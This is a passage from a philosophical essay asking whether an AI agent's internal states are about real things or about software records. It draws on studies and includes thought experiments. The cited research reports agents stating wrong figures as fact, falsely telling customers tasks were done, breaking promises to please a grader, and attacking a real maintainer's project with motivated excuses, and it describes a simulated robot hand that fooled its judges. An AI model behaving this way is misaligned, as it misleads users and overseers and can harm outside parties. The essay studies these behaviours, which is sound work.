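Some bad results are harder to spot. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases, and planned a tool failure in each of 2,100 runs. When the system denied permission to read the data, the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result in 78.1 per cent of runs, and stated a wrong answer as fact in 15.3 per cent. When the tool returned part of the data as if it were complete, the agent stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3 per cent of runs. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of half the rows, when the correct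 figure was $48,750. Every task had another route to the right answer, but the agents had no particular reason to look for it.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) had agents query a catalogue for the number of records that met two or three conditions. The catalogue sometimes failed to apply a condition and returned a plausible but wrong number marked as a success. Seven open-weight models then gave wrong answers in 74.0 per cent of runs.

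The researchers next had the harness check each number with extra queries. The number of records that meet a condition and the number that don't should add up to the total, so a mismatch shows that something is wrong. When the harness warned the agents about a mismatch, their average stated confidence fell to 0.43, from 1.00 in runs without faults. Of the wrong answers, 40 per cent mentioned the warning, but 70.1 per cent of answers were still wrong.

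A prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined", combined with the warning, cut wrong answers to 18.2 per cent, although the figure ranged from 0 to 59 per cent across models. With the same prompt but no warning, 73.3 per cent of answers were still wrong.

This pattern fits success semantics, in which a belief and a goal together produce an action. The warning gave the agents a state that could serve as a belief that the number was unreliable. The prompt changed their task from giving a number to giving one only if they could support it. Most models changed their answers only when they had both the warning and the prompt. An agent that has to produce a number might report the suspect one even if it believes the number is wrong, as a student might guess in an exam.

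### One error message, two outcomes

Actions allow a sharper test than looking things up, because researchers can keep the message the same and vary what happened. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built six simulated services, including billing and email, in which a request could time out before or after it took effect. The agent received the same message in both cases. Li tested nine models in a total of 25,930 runs.

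After a timeout, an agent whose only goal was an acknowledgement would resend the request until it got one, while an agent whose goal was for the customer to pay exactly once would first check the list of charges and stop if the charge was there. The six strongest models usually checked first. When the request had gone through, they repeated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent for two weaker models. The instructions included a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, which may have encouraged caution. When Li removed that sentence, the strongest models did as well as before, but weaker and faster ones made markedly more duplicates.

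This is fairly good evidence that the strongest models don't aim only at acknowledgements. It doesn't show that they aim at the restaurant itself, though, because a list of charges is another software record. Checking the booking record would likewise show that a booking exists, but not that the restaurant will be open.

The same models did badly when they checked too early. When a request timed out but still took effect 90 seconds later, they duplicated the action in 56 per cent of runs. Typically they checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

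Li proves that when the service can't recognise a repeated request, no amount of checking can prevent duplicates unless the agent knows a limit on how long a request can be delayed. An agent that always completes the task when the original request is lost must send a second request at some point. If the original is only slow and takes effect after that point, the agent has received the same messages up to then, so it still sends the second request and the action happens twice. An agent whose states were about the charge itself would make the same mistake, so these duplicates are no evidence that an agent's states are about messages.

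Checking is less common across a wider range of models. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) used a tool that returned the same server error whether or not the action had taken effect. Averaged over 16 models, agents mishandled the error in 49.7 per cent of runs, for example by repeating an action without checking whether it had worked. The error hardly affected Claude Fable 5.1, which completed 96.6 per cent of tasks without it and 96.2 per cent with it, but Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 83.1 to 64.4 per cent. So an answer about what B refers to in one model may not hold for another.

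Developers can also have other software make the decision instead of the model. When the harness built by Dip and colleagues withheld any number that failed its test, wrong answers fell to 1.7 per cent. The software in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) checks whether an action has already taken effect before the agent can repeat it. These checks make the agent as a whole respond better to outcomes, but this could be true whatever the model's own states are about.

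### When the agent reports that it has finished

Researchers can also compare an agent's final report with the actual state of the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) does this for simulated customer-service tasks, where a database records whether a refund or a flight change went through. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 36 per cent of these they told the customer that the task was done. The figure ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

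In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, nearly half the failures ended in a false claim of success. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result, only 3 per cent did. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so Advani treats the link between the customer's ability to check and the lower rate of false claims as a hypothesis. If it holds, one explanation is that a customer who replies that the phone still doesn't work gives the agent a second way to learn whether the fix worked.

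Some false reports come from agents that never looked at the result. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents produced computer-aided designs. Agents given a single attempt declared a faulty design finished in 22 of 156 attempts, compared with 5 of 156 for agents that had to measure the design first.

Other agents check their work, but not thoroughly enough. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see them all, but the page still requested 100. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process undid every repair to a database about once a second, and in 11 of 17 runs the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. In each of those 11, it had tested the database once by writing to it, and the write succeeded because it happened just before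 the fault returned.

We also can't tell from a report what the agent believes. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots by writing code, and compared their claims with an independent check. A system using OpenAI's Astra correctly reported failure in 70.0 per cent of its failed attempts, and two systems using Claude Opus did so in 36.8 and 29.3 per cent. Some of the other failed attempts ended before the agent reported anything. Where an agent claimed success after failing, it may have believed the claim or may have learned that such claims score well.

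### Whether the agent aims to please its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) investigated what models aim at by changing their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, from different stages of one training run. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

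Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40 per cent and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

The documents had to describe both parties. If they had described only the grader, a model might have assumed that users or developers wanted the same thing and changed its behaviour to please them.

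The researchers also ran the test with matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They measured how far a model sided with the grader, G, over another party, D, as

Δ = logit R(G wants f, D doesn't) − logit R(D wants f, G doesn't)

R is the share of the model's outputs that have feature f, and the logit of a share p is log(p / (1 − p)). The logit gives more weight to changes near 0 or 1, where p has little room to move. If f is breaking the promise, the figures above give a Δ of about 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. Averaged over 14 coding tests, Δ rose from the early to the late versions whenever the grader was one of the two parties in conflict. It changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and developers, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to everything they read.

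The evidence comes from one training run of one model, and the rise was less clear on some tests than on others. The extra documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, this is better evidence about goals than a false report is, because the researchers changed a suspected cause of the behaviour and measured the effect.

The experiment avoids a problem for success semantics, that of having to work out beliefs and desires together. Højmark and colleagues chose the models' beliefs by writing the documents, and inferred their goals from what the models did. But they had to assume that the resulting states were about the grader and OpenAI's leaders, so the experiment can't explain how those states got their content, which is what success semantics is supposed to do.

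A model that acts only to get a high score from its grader can still have beliefs about things other than messages. The grader is a process outside the model, and its score may never appear in the model's context. If the grader checks whether the party got a table, the agent still needs accurate information about whether the restaurant will be open. An agent can also represent a fact correctly and act badly. In one example the researchers selected, the late version described its own plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead with it.

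### Information that doesn't guide action

According to success semantics, B has a truth condition only if it helps to cause actions. It isn't enough that researchers can work out the restaurant's opening days from the model's internal activity.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this difference in a small maze. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, moving up, down, left or right at each step. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. Separately, they used the model's choices to estimate how much it valued each situation in the maze. The belief-action gap is then

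R = (highest expected value of any action) − (expected value of the action taken)

Both expected values use the probabilities from the probes. Suppose a probe of the booking agent gives a 90 per cent chance that the restaurant will be closed. A table there is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and a guaranteed table at another restaurant is worth 0.8. If the agent books the first restaurant anyway, the expected value is 0.1 when it could have been 0.8, so R is 0.7. Finding out for certain before choosing would raise the best expected value only to 0.82 (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8), so the agent's main problem is that it doesn't use the information it has.

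Over 3,194 decisions in the maze, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 when it could write out its reasoning first. The model's estimated beliefs did not become more accurate. In situations left out of the probes' training, the probes identified the model's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 13.1 per cent after it. In three cases the researchers described, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and still chose to move that way.

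The estimates of what the model valued predicted 29.2 per cent of new choices before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it. Random guessing among four moves would get about 25 per cent, so part of the measured gap may come from poor estimates.

The researchers also tried to control the model's moves by pushing its internal activity in a direction associated with a particular move. This produced the move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as a random push of equal size. Editing the written reasoning worked much better. Even when the model gave its first choice a probability of at least 95 per cent, adding a sentence in favour of its second choice changed the move in 62.5 per cent of cases.

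A probe can accurately decode activity that the rest of the model doesn't use, and success semantics would give such activity no truth condition. The failed pushes don't show that this happened in the maze. A different push might have worked, and these were aimed at the choice of move, not at a belief about the maze. But the written reasoning clearly affected the moves, so in an agent that reasons in writing, B may be partly in the text.

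### Varying the restaurant and the message separately

None of these experiments both varies the outcome and the confirmation independently and alters the internal state that is supposed to represent one of them. Researchers could do all of this with a small restaurant that has room for anyone who comes and tosses a coin to decide whether to open on its quietest evenings. Its booking software would accept or refuse each request by a separate coin toss. A user who wants dinner could then face four cases, since the restaurant may be open or closed whether the booking is accepted or refused.

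| Restaurant | Message | Agent that tracks confirmations | Agent that tracks the restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Confirmed | Keeps the plan | Keeps the plan |
| Closed | Confirmed | Keeps the plan | Books elsewhere |
| Open | Refused | Books elsewhere | Keeps the plan |
| Closed | Refused | Books elsewhere | Books elsewhere |

The agent also needs some way to find out whether the restaurant is open, such as the phone number of an owner who knows the result of the toss. Otherwise it would receive the same messages in either case and could not behave differently.

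Suppose the agent books elsewhere in 5, 65, 25 and 95 per cent of runs, in the order of the table. Closing the restaurant while keeping the message the same raises the rate by an average of ((65 − 5) + (95 − 25)) / 2, or 65 percentage points. Changing the message while keeping the restaurant the same raises it by an average of ((25 − 5) + (95 − 65)) / 2, or 25 points. This agent would respond to both, but more to whether the restaurant is closed than to the message.

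Researchers should score the outcome and the agent's report separately, as *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) does for agents in simulated physical environments and *MCAIR* (2026) does for completion reports. They should also vary the wording of the messages. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models would reuse the identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original identifier in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled a spare one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". A wording effect that large could easily be mistaken for a difference in what the agent is tracking.

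During each run, the researchers would record the model's internal activity and train one probe to detect whether the restaurant is open and another to detect whether the software accepted the booking. The probes would be hard to tell apart with ordinary bookings, where the two facts nearly always go together, but in these runs the facts would agree only half the time.

The researchers would then push the activity towards "closed" without changing any message, and compare the effect with that of a random push of the same size. If they have found B and it is about the restaurant, the push should make the agent book dinner elsewhere, call off the courier and warn the guest who wants to collect a coat. It should not change what the agent does for the traveller who needs only proof of a booking. If the push changes what the agent does about bookings but not about the courier or the coat, that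 supports the software reading. If it changes nothing, the probe may have found information that the agent doesn't use, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong edit.

To test the effect of selection history, the researchers could train two copies of a model on bookings where the confirmation often doesn't match whether the dinner happens. They would score one copy on dinners and the other on confirmations, then give both the test. If only the copy scored on dinners followed the restaurant, its training would explain the difference. If the copy scored on confirmations also followed the restaurant, its states would be about the restaurant under the dispositional version of success semantics, but under the historical version the reason would have to lie in the model's earlier training.

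## Training with simulated tools and customers

Much of an agent's training takes place in sandboxes, closed software environments that simulate tools, data and sometimes people. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions cost, complexity, privacy and access as obstacles to collecting training data from real services, and few restaurants would tolerate thousands of mistaken bookings. So B's training may never have involved a real restaurant.

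### A shop made of files

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe one of the most widely used sandboxes, which simulates customer service at an online shop and an airline. The shop has four main parts:

- **Database:** files that list 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.
- **Tools:** 15 short programs that the agent can call, seven of which can change the database.
- **Customer:** a language model that follows written instructions the agent can't see.
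- **Grader:** a program that compares the database at the end of the conversation with a target version.

The agent also receives the shop's rules. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The rules allow only one return or exchange per order, and Davis's instructions are to choose whichever saves more money. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchanges save $41.64, so the agent should request only the return. The order's status then changes to "return requested", but nobody sends back a bottle because none exists.

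The score is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, and r_output is 1 if the agent's replies contained the required information, here the two sums of money. Otherwise each is 0.

Scoring an agent by the final database is better than scoring it by confirmation messages. With the airline's booking tool, for example, the agent must work out how many bags the passenger has to pay for. If it enters the wrong number, it can get a normal reply from the tool and still score 0, because the database is wrong. The grader can therefore favour internal states of the agent that track the database over those that track the tool's messages. It still misses some failures. For example, an agent can score 1 even if it breaks the rules by requesting a return without asking the customer to confirm.

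Sierra, the company behind the original benchmark, released *τ³-Bench* in 2026, adding a simulated bank with 698 internal documents. To deal with a disputed payment, an agent might have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Success still means making the right changes to a simulated database. When Sierra released the benchmark, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25 per cent of the banking tasks. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max ranked first on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. It scored 51.3 per cent, less than a percentage point ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

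### From the grader to the weights

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench to test agents, but Zhao and colleagues used its 165 tasks to train three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, with GPT-4o playing the customer. They dropped the requirement on the content of the agent's replies because it made learning to use the tools harder for the model. The score then depended only on whether the agent completed the task.

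The model made eight attempts at each task, and the training method compared each score with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the eight scores) / (their standard deviation)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an A of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, and training makes the model's outputs in the successful attempts more probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. Zhao and colleagues also left the customer's messages and the tools' replies out of this calculation, so training changed what the model did without teaching it to predict what the database would return.

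Training consisted of 25 passes through the tasks, or about 33,000 attempts. The tools and customers were simulated, so no one actually took a flight or returned a water bottle.

Before this stage, the models had learned from about 2,000 example conversations in nine scenarios. In five of the scenarios, even the tools were simulated, with a language model making up each reply from a small invented database. The tools in the other four ran on real servers.

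### A simulated business

Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, simulates a business over a much longer period. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. A program uses the price, the day of the week, the weather and similar factors to calculate how much customers buy.

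An agent can be wrong about this simulated business. In an early run, one tried to fill the vending machine with stock that had not yet arrived. There was no physical delivery, and stock counted as "arrived" once the simulated date reached the delivery date in the program. A sandbox can therefore provide the difference between getting things right and getting them wrong that any theory of content needs.

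Some outside facts did affect the results. In the original version, a language model wrote the suppliers' replies using web searches about real products, so a real wholesale price could influence an agent's score. No real purchases affected the score, because the customers were simulated.

### The case for database rows

Suppose a developer trains the booking agent in a sandbox like τ-bench. The database has a row for each day, the row for Friday reads "open", and the grader checks whether the agent has added the right booking. On the historical version of success semantics, where past successes determine content, there is a simple argument that B is not about a restaurant:

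1. B's content depends on what affected the scores that led training to keep states like B.
2. In the sandbox, those scores depended on the database, the tools, the simulated customer and the agent's own actions.
3. No fact about a restaurant affected them, because there was no restaurant.
4. B's success in training depended on what the row for Friday contained.
5. So B is about the row.

The argument is stronger here than it was for an agent scored on confirmations from real restaurants. Real tables could still matter indirectly to that agent's training, because they were the reason the developers trusted confirmations. In the sandbox, the scores and the changes to the weights would be the same even if every restaurant in the world closed permanently.

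A developer could make the simulation more demanding, for example by adding a hidden database row that reads "closed for a wedding", which the booking tool ignores and the grader checks. Training would then favour an agent that phones a simulated owner before it books. That agent would have learned not to trust the booking tool, which is useful, but on this argument its states would be about the hidden row.

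The kind of row the states are about is less clear. Under the schedule that Zhao and colleagues used, the model attempts each task 200 times, each time starting from a fresh copy of the same data. B can't be about the row in any one copy, so it must be about a type of row. If the type includes any row that does the same job in a booking system, it includes the row in a real restaurant's software. In that case, the argument leads to the software reading of the agent's states after its release.

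### Starting in the vat

The dispositional version, where content depends on what would succeed now, also implies that B is about a row during training, but it gives a different result for what happens afterwards. The brain-in-a-vat thought experiment helps to show why. Scientists remove someone's brain, keep it alive in a vat, and connect it to a program that responds to its signals just as her body and surroundings used to.

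On Shojaeenejad's theory, which starts from desires to be in certain states, the program would now make the brain's simplest beliefs true or false. Suppose the brain wants a cherry-like taste, believes that the round red thing in front of it will provide one, and sends the signal to reach for the thing and eat it. There is no fruit, so whether the taste follows depends on how the program responds to that signal.

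A sandbox-trained agent moves in the opposite direction, starting in the vat and then leaving it. When a developer connects it to a live service, B's content changes from the row to the restaurant, although the weights stay the same.

Leaving the sandbox extends B to the restaurant only if the agent wants a table. If its basic desire is for the state it enters on reading "confirmed", the move shifts B from simulated booking software to real booking software.

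The theory also limits what the simplest states can represent. Someone who can't taste the difference between real cherries and perfect imitations can still care about that difference, but only with more complex states, such as beliefs about what causes the taste. Similarly, an agent that receives the same messages from a real restaurant and a simulated one would need states about where its messages come from to represent the difference.

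### Content from before the sandbox

Defenders of the restaurant reading can answer the row argument by pointing out that the sandbox is only the last stage of training. The Qwen3 models had already learned from a huge amount of text by people who eat in restaurants. Sandbox training may have taught them to use an existing state about opening days in a tool call, without creating a new state about rows. Similarly, a trainee pilot in a flight simulator has thoughts about real runways because she knew what a runway was before she started.

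The details of the training method give this some support. It strengthens successful attempts, so the model must already succeed occasionally. It also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, by β times a measure of how far the two models' output probabilities differ. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.001, small enough that the penalty would slow a large change but not prevent it.

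On the historical version, the reply works only if the earlier training gave the state its content. Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning for accuracy can do this. Cojocariu, who thinks a model trained on text merely borrows people's connection to the world, would say the earlier training left no content to reuse.

Reuse can also change something's function. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly, and flight is now part of their function. If B has lasted through sandbox training because it helps the agent deal with rows, it may have acquired the function of tracking rows as well as, or instead of, restaurants.

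Researchers could test for reuse by finding the state that makes the agent book Friday in the sandbox, altering it, and then asking the model about the opening hours of real restaurants. If the answers change too, the two tasks share a state. If only the booking changes, sandbox training has probably produced a separate state, and the reply fails for that state.

This reply is unnecessary for the dispositional version once the agent has live tools, because the agent's current situation already connects B to the restaurant.

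### Does it help that the sandbox resembles real services?

Yao and colleagues modelled their simulated shop on real ones, though they used the simplest databases that would work. The simulated shop has a tool for returns because real shops accept them. Facts about real businesses therefore affected the scores indirectly.

But only general facts can affect the scores in this way. A simulated restaurant might close on certain days, as real ones do, but it would not include one family's wedding. General facts may be enough for the historical version, which requires a history only for the general method of using opening hours to make bookings.

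On the historical version, it could matter that developers designed the sandbox to match real restaurants. The resemblance by itself adds nothing, since a sandbox that matched them by accident would produce the same scores. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the functions that fix content in Shea's theory can come from design as well as from learning. A smoke alarm that engineers have tested only with artificial smoke still has the function of detecting fires. Similarly, if developers train an agent so that it can make real bookings, its states might have the function of tracking real restaurants.

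But the alarm gets its function from what its makers intended. If B gets its content the same way, that content depends on people's intentions, and Harnad's symbol grounding problem was how a system could have meanings that don't depend on them. The reply therefore works for someone who is satisfied with the kind of meaning that alarms and fuel gauges have, but not for someone who wants the agent's states to mean something in their own right.

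Simulated customers also resemble real ones imperfectly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people, kept the agent and the grader the same, and found that the people behaved differently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for human ones. Using people doesn't remove the problem about content, because the grader still checks a database and no real aeroplane is involved.

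A more important difference is that sandboxes tend to contain all the answers. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build a customer-service agent, the designers put every policy fact in at least one document or gave it to the simulated client, and checked that the documents agreed with one another. They note that real projects have no such guarantee. An agent trained in such a sandbox could learn to assume that the answer is always on file somewhere, which was not the case on the Friday of the wedding.

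The two versions of the theory describe such mismatches differently. τ-bench allows only one return or exchange per order, a rule that Yao and colleagues say helped keep the design simple. If an agent takes this rule to a real shop that allows several returns, then on the dispositional version it now has a false belief about that shop, while on the row reading it has a true belief about a type of database that the shop doesn't use.

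### When developers respond to real failures

Developers make changes in response to users' complaints, and the next model behaves differently. Sierra, for example, attributes the additions in τ³-Bench partly to its experience of deploying agents. If enough diners complain about arriving at closed restaurants, a developer may add closed restaurants to the sandbox. What happened at real restaurants would then help to explain why the next model has the states it has.

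That is the right kind of explanation for the historical version, but it may be too coarse to give content to a particular state. Suppose a company tries out four versions of its agent on real diners and keeps the one with the fewest complaints. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits (log₂ 4), while 33,000 scores of 0 or 1 can carry up to 33,000 bits. The company also keeps or rejects each version as a whole, so B might survive only because the model it belonged to was polite.

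Natural selection also works on whole animals, but reproduction mixes their genes over many generations, so a useful trait can spread without the others that once came with it. Selection among a few model releases a year can't separate traits in this way.

A developer can do better by reading the complaints, working out that opening hours were the problem, and changing the sandbox accordingly. The real failures then affect the model through the developer's understanding of them, much as facts reach a chatbot through the people who rate its answers. If content can pass through raters, it can presumably pass through developers too, but only from the complaints they act on. On the dispositional version, none of this is necessary, because B's present success conditions don't depend on whether anyone has complained.

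### Swampman and the agent with the wrong past

Alternatively, B might become about restaurants after the agent's release. Shea thinks that the states of Swampman, the accidental duplicate with no past, can acquire content as Swampman gets feedback and settles into habits that work. The states of an agent that has just left the sandbox could acquire content in the same way.

It would have to keep learning, though, through either new weights or notes. *τ^τ-Bench* leaves learning from live traffic for future work.

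Swampman's states start with no content, but the agent's training may have already made its states about rows, so any new content has to displace the old. Successful dinners do little to displace it, because the row and the restaurant agree whenever a dinner goes ahead. Bookings that ended at a locked door matter more. Suppose the agent hears about several of them and learns to phone any restaurant whose web page looks neglected. It now enters B in slightly different circumstances, and the best explanation of the change involves restaurants that were closed while their software accepted bookings.

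There may be no exact moment when B stops being about the row. This is a little uncomfortable, but it also follows from Shea's answer to Swampman and from any theory on which content develops gradually. On the dispositional version, the change happens at an easily identified moment, when someone connects the live tools.

### Do models treat real targets differently?

If training in sandboxes left models with states only about simulated things, we might expect them to ignore the difference between a simulated target and a real one. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a case in which a model seemed to do that. In July 2026 the institute, a government body that tests AI systems, was running a cybersecurity exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to attack a real software project and referred to its maintainer, who had nothing to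 do with the exercise, as part of the simulation. The institute reported that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that going ahead would do harm and was outside its task. When it resumed the task instead, it went ahead in every run, even with 16 additions. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would harm real people.

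The answers, and the models' written reasoning in a larger set of 100 simulated exercises, suggest that the models can represent the difference. Most of the models, in a majority of their runs, considered whether the internet services they were using were simulated. Mythos 5 weighed technical evidence about what was producing the replies, and sometimes concluded that a service was real and sometimes that it was fake. On Shojaeenejad's theory, an agent needs this kind of reasoning about causes to represent the difference between things that otherwise seem the same.

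The attacks don't show that the models' states were only about simulations. Someone who drives recklessly both in a video game and on the road may still know the difference. Mythos 5 might have represented the maintainer as real but given more weight to finishing the task.

There is some evidence that it mattered to the model whether the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues collected the clearly invalid reasons that models gave when asked this question, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, which favours whatever conclusion makes the current plan acceptable. A model indifferent to whether its target was real would not have needed such excuses. However, models wrote out reasoning about harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

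The evidence changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions, which is awkward for success semantics. One explanation is that a single belief about the maintainer guided both, but the model's goal overrode it during the task. Another is that one state guided the answers and a different state guided the attack, in which case we can't use the answers to find out what the second state was about.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. The models tended to ignore or misread signs that the systems they were attacking were real. Both versions of the theory can count this as an error. On the dispositional version, the models had false beliefs about the real systems on which their success depended.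 On the historical version, they erred as a frog does when it snaps at something other than a fly.

Newer Claude models behave better in the simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to carry out the final stage of an attack on an outside party in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. This could be because developers corrected the model after real failures. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which change explains the improvement. The findings also come only from cybersecurity exercises, where a simulated target is normal.

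A booking would make a cleaner test, because someone who wants dinner needs a real restaurant. Researchers could give an agent two booking tools that return identical confirmations, one connected to a restaurant and the other to a test server that discards every reservation. The agent would have to work out which was which, for example by asking the restaurant whether it had received a booking. An agent that tracks restaurants should use the live tool for a diner and the test server for a developer who only wants to check that the booking form works, while an agent that tracks rows would have no reason to prefer either.

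The restaurant in this test would probably have to be real, because an agent might recognise a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it so often recognised that it was in one. In the larger set of exercises, it stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. An agent that knew neither tool led to a dinner would have no reason to prefer one, even if its states were about restaurants.

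## Robots that learn from physical success and failure

When a robot tries to lift a mug, the mug is real, and a camera shows within a second whether it has left the table. Robots therefore seem to avoid the problem of the missing restaurant. But most of what goes into a robot's software comes from text, recordings of people's movements or simulated objects, so actual lifts may have had little effect on the software.

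Suppose a robot in the restaurant has to fetch a mug from table 12. Call M the internal state that makes it close its gripper in a particular place. M could be about a mug being there (the mug reading) or about a mug-shaped pattern in the camera image (the image reading). If the camera picks up a picture of a mug on a placemat instead of a real mug, M is true on the image reading but false on the mug reading, and the gripper closes on nothing.

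### A language model with a separate controller

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) described an early design of this kind, SayCan, in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a mug" and "pick up the mug", which a separate controller carries out. To choose the next one, the system gives each skill a score:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill will succeed here)

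The language model computes the first number from the wording of the request, and a second network computes the other from the camera image. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the mug" 0.5 and "find a mug" 0.3. If there is no mug in view, the second network might give them 0.1 and 0.9, so the scores are 0.05 and 0.27 and the robot searches for a mug. Once a mug is in view, picking it up gets the higher score, and the controller moves the arm.

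The system then adds "pick up the mug" to the list of steps in the language model's prompt, even if the mug slipped. The camera may show an empty gripper, which can lower the success estimates for later steps, but the language model's input is the same either way.

Nobody trained SayCan's language model on the robot's results, so its weights are the same whether a skill works or fails. The success estimates came from reinforcement learning, much of it in a simulator, with a reward of 1 if the skill worked and 0 if it didn't. Lifting a mug could therefore help shape states in the controller and the success estimates, but not in the language model.

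Developers still use versions of this design. Google DeepMind (2025) described a model that plans a robot's task and writes the code to carry it out. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot.

### One model from camera to fingers

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single network that takes in the camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints several times a second, and outputs the next few movements. If the mug slides as the fingers touch it, the next image shows it in a new place and the next movements change. M is in the same network as the states that respond to the word "mug", and training can adjust them together.

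A robot that can lift mugs did not necessarily learn from its own success at lifting them. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's creator explains that someone usually operates the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns to copy the movements. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter this way, with cameras but no force sensors.

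In copying, training penalises the model according to how far its movement is from the person's, regardless of whether the mug rose. If the developers kept a recording in which the mug slipped, the model would learn from it as it would from any other. Real lifts affect what the model learns indirectly, because the people adjusted their movements until the mug came up and developers tend to throw away failed recordings. Facts about mugs therefore reach the model through people who can see mugs, much as facts reach a chatbot through the people who rate its answers.

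The model's own successes can matter if developers train it further on its own attempts. In 2025 Physical Intelligence published a method called RECAP, in which people label each attempt as a success or failure and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain before the task is done. Suppose it predicts 20 steps before the robot reaches for the mug. Five steps later, with the handle between the fingers, it predicts 10. The movements are then worth

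20 − 10 − 5 = 5

because they saved five steps more than they took. If the mug slips and the prediction goes up to 30, they are worth 20 − 30 − 5 = −15. The VLA learns from both kinds of movement, marked as better or worse than expected, and at work it produces the better kind.

| Part of the robot | What training adjusts it to do | Does it matter whether a mug was lifted? |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan's language model | Continue text | No |
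| SayCan's success estimates | Predict whether a skill will work | Yes, though often the mug was simulated |
| VLA trained by copying | Match a person's movements | Only through the person and the choice of recordings |
| VLA trained on its own attempts | Finish the task, and sooner | Yes, as far as the labels are right |

### How developers decide that a grasp succeeded

The last row depends on the labels, which are a kind of confirmation signal. For SayCan's trials on real robots, three people watched a video of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if two of them agreed the robot had done what it was told.

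When people judge a robot by video, training can reward behavior that only looks successful. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the judges to be grasping it. The error resembles the Friday of the wedding, except that it was repeatable and training reinforced it. On the historical version of success semantics, the hand's states were about how things looked from the camera, because its successes depended on that.

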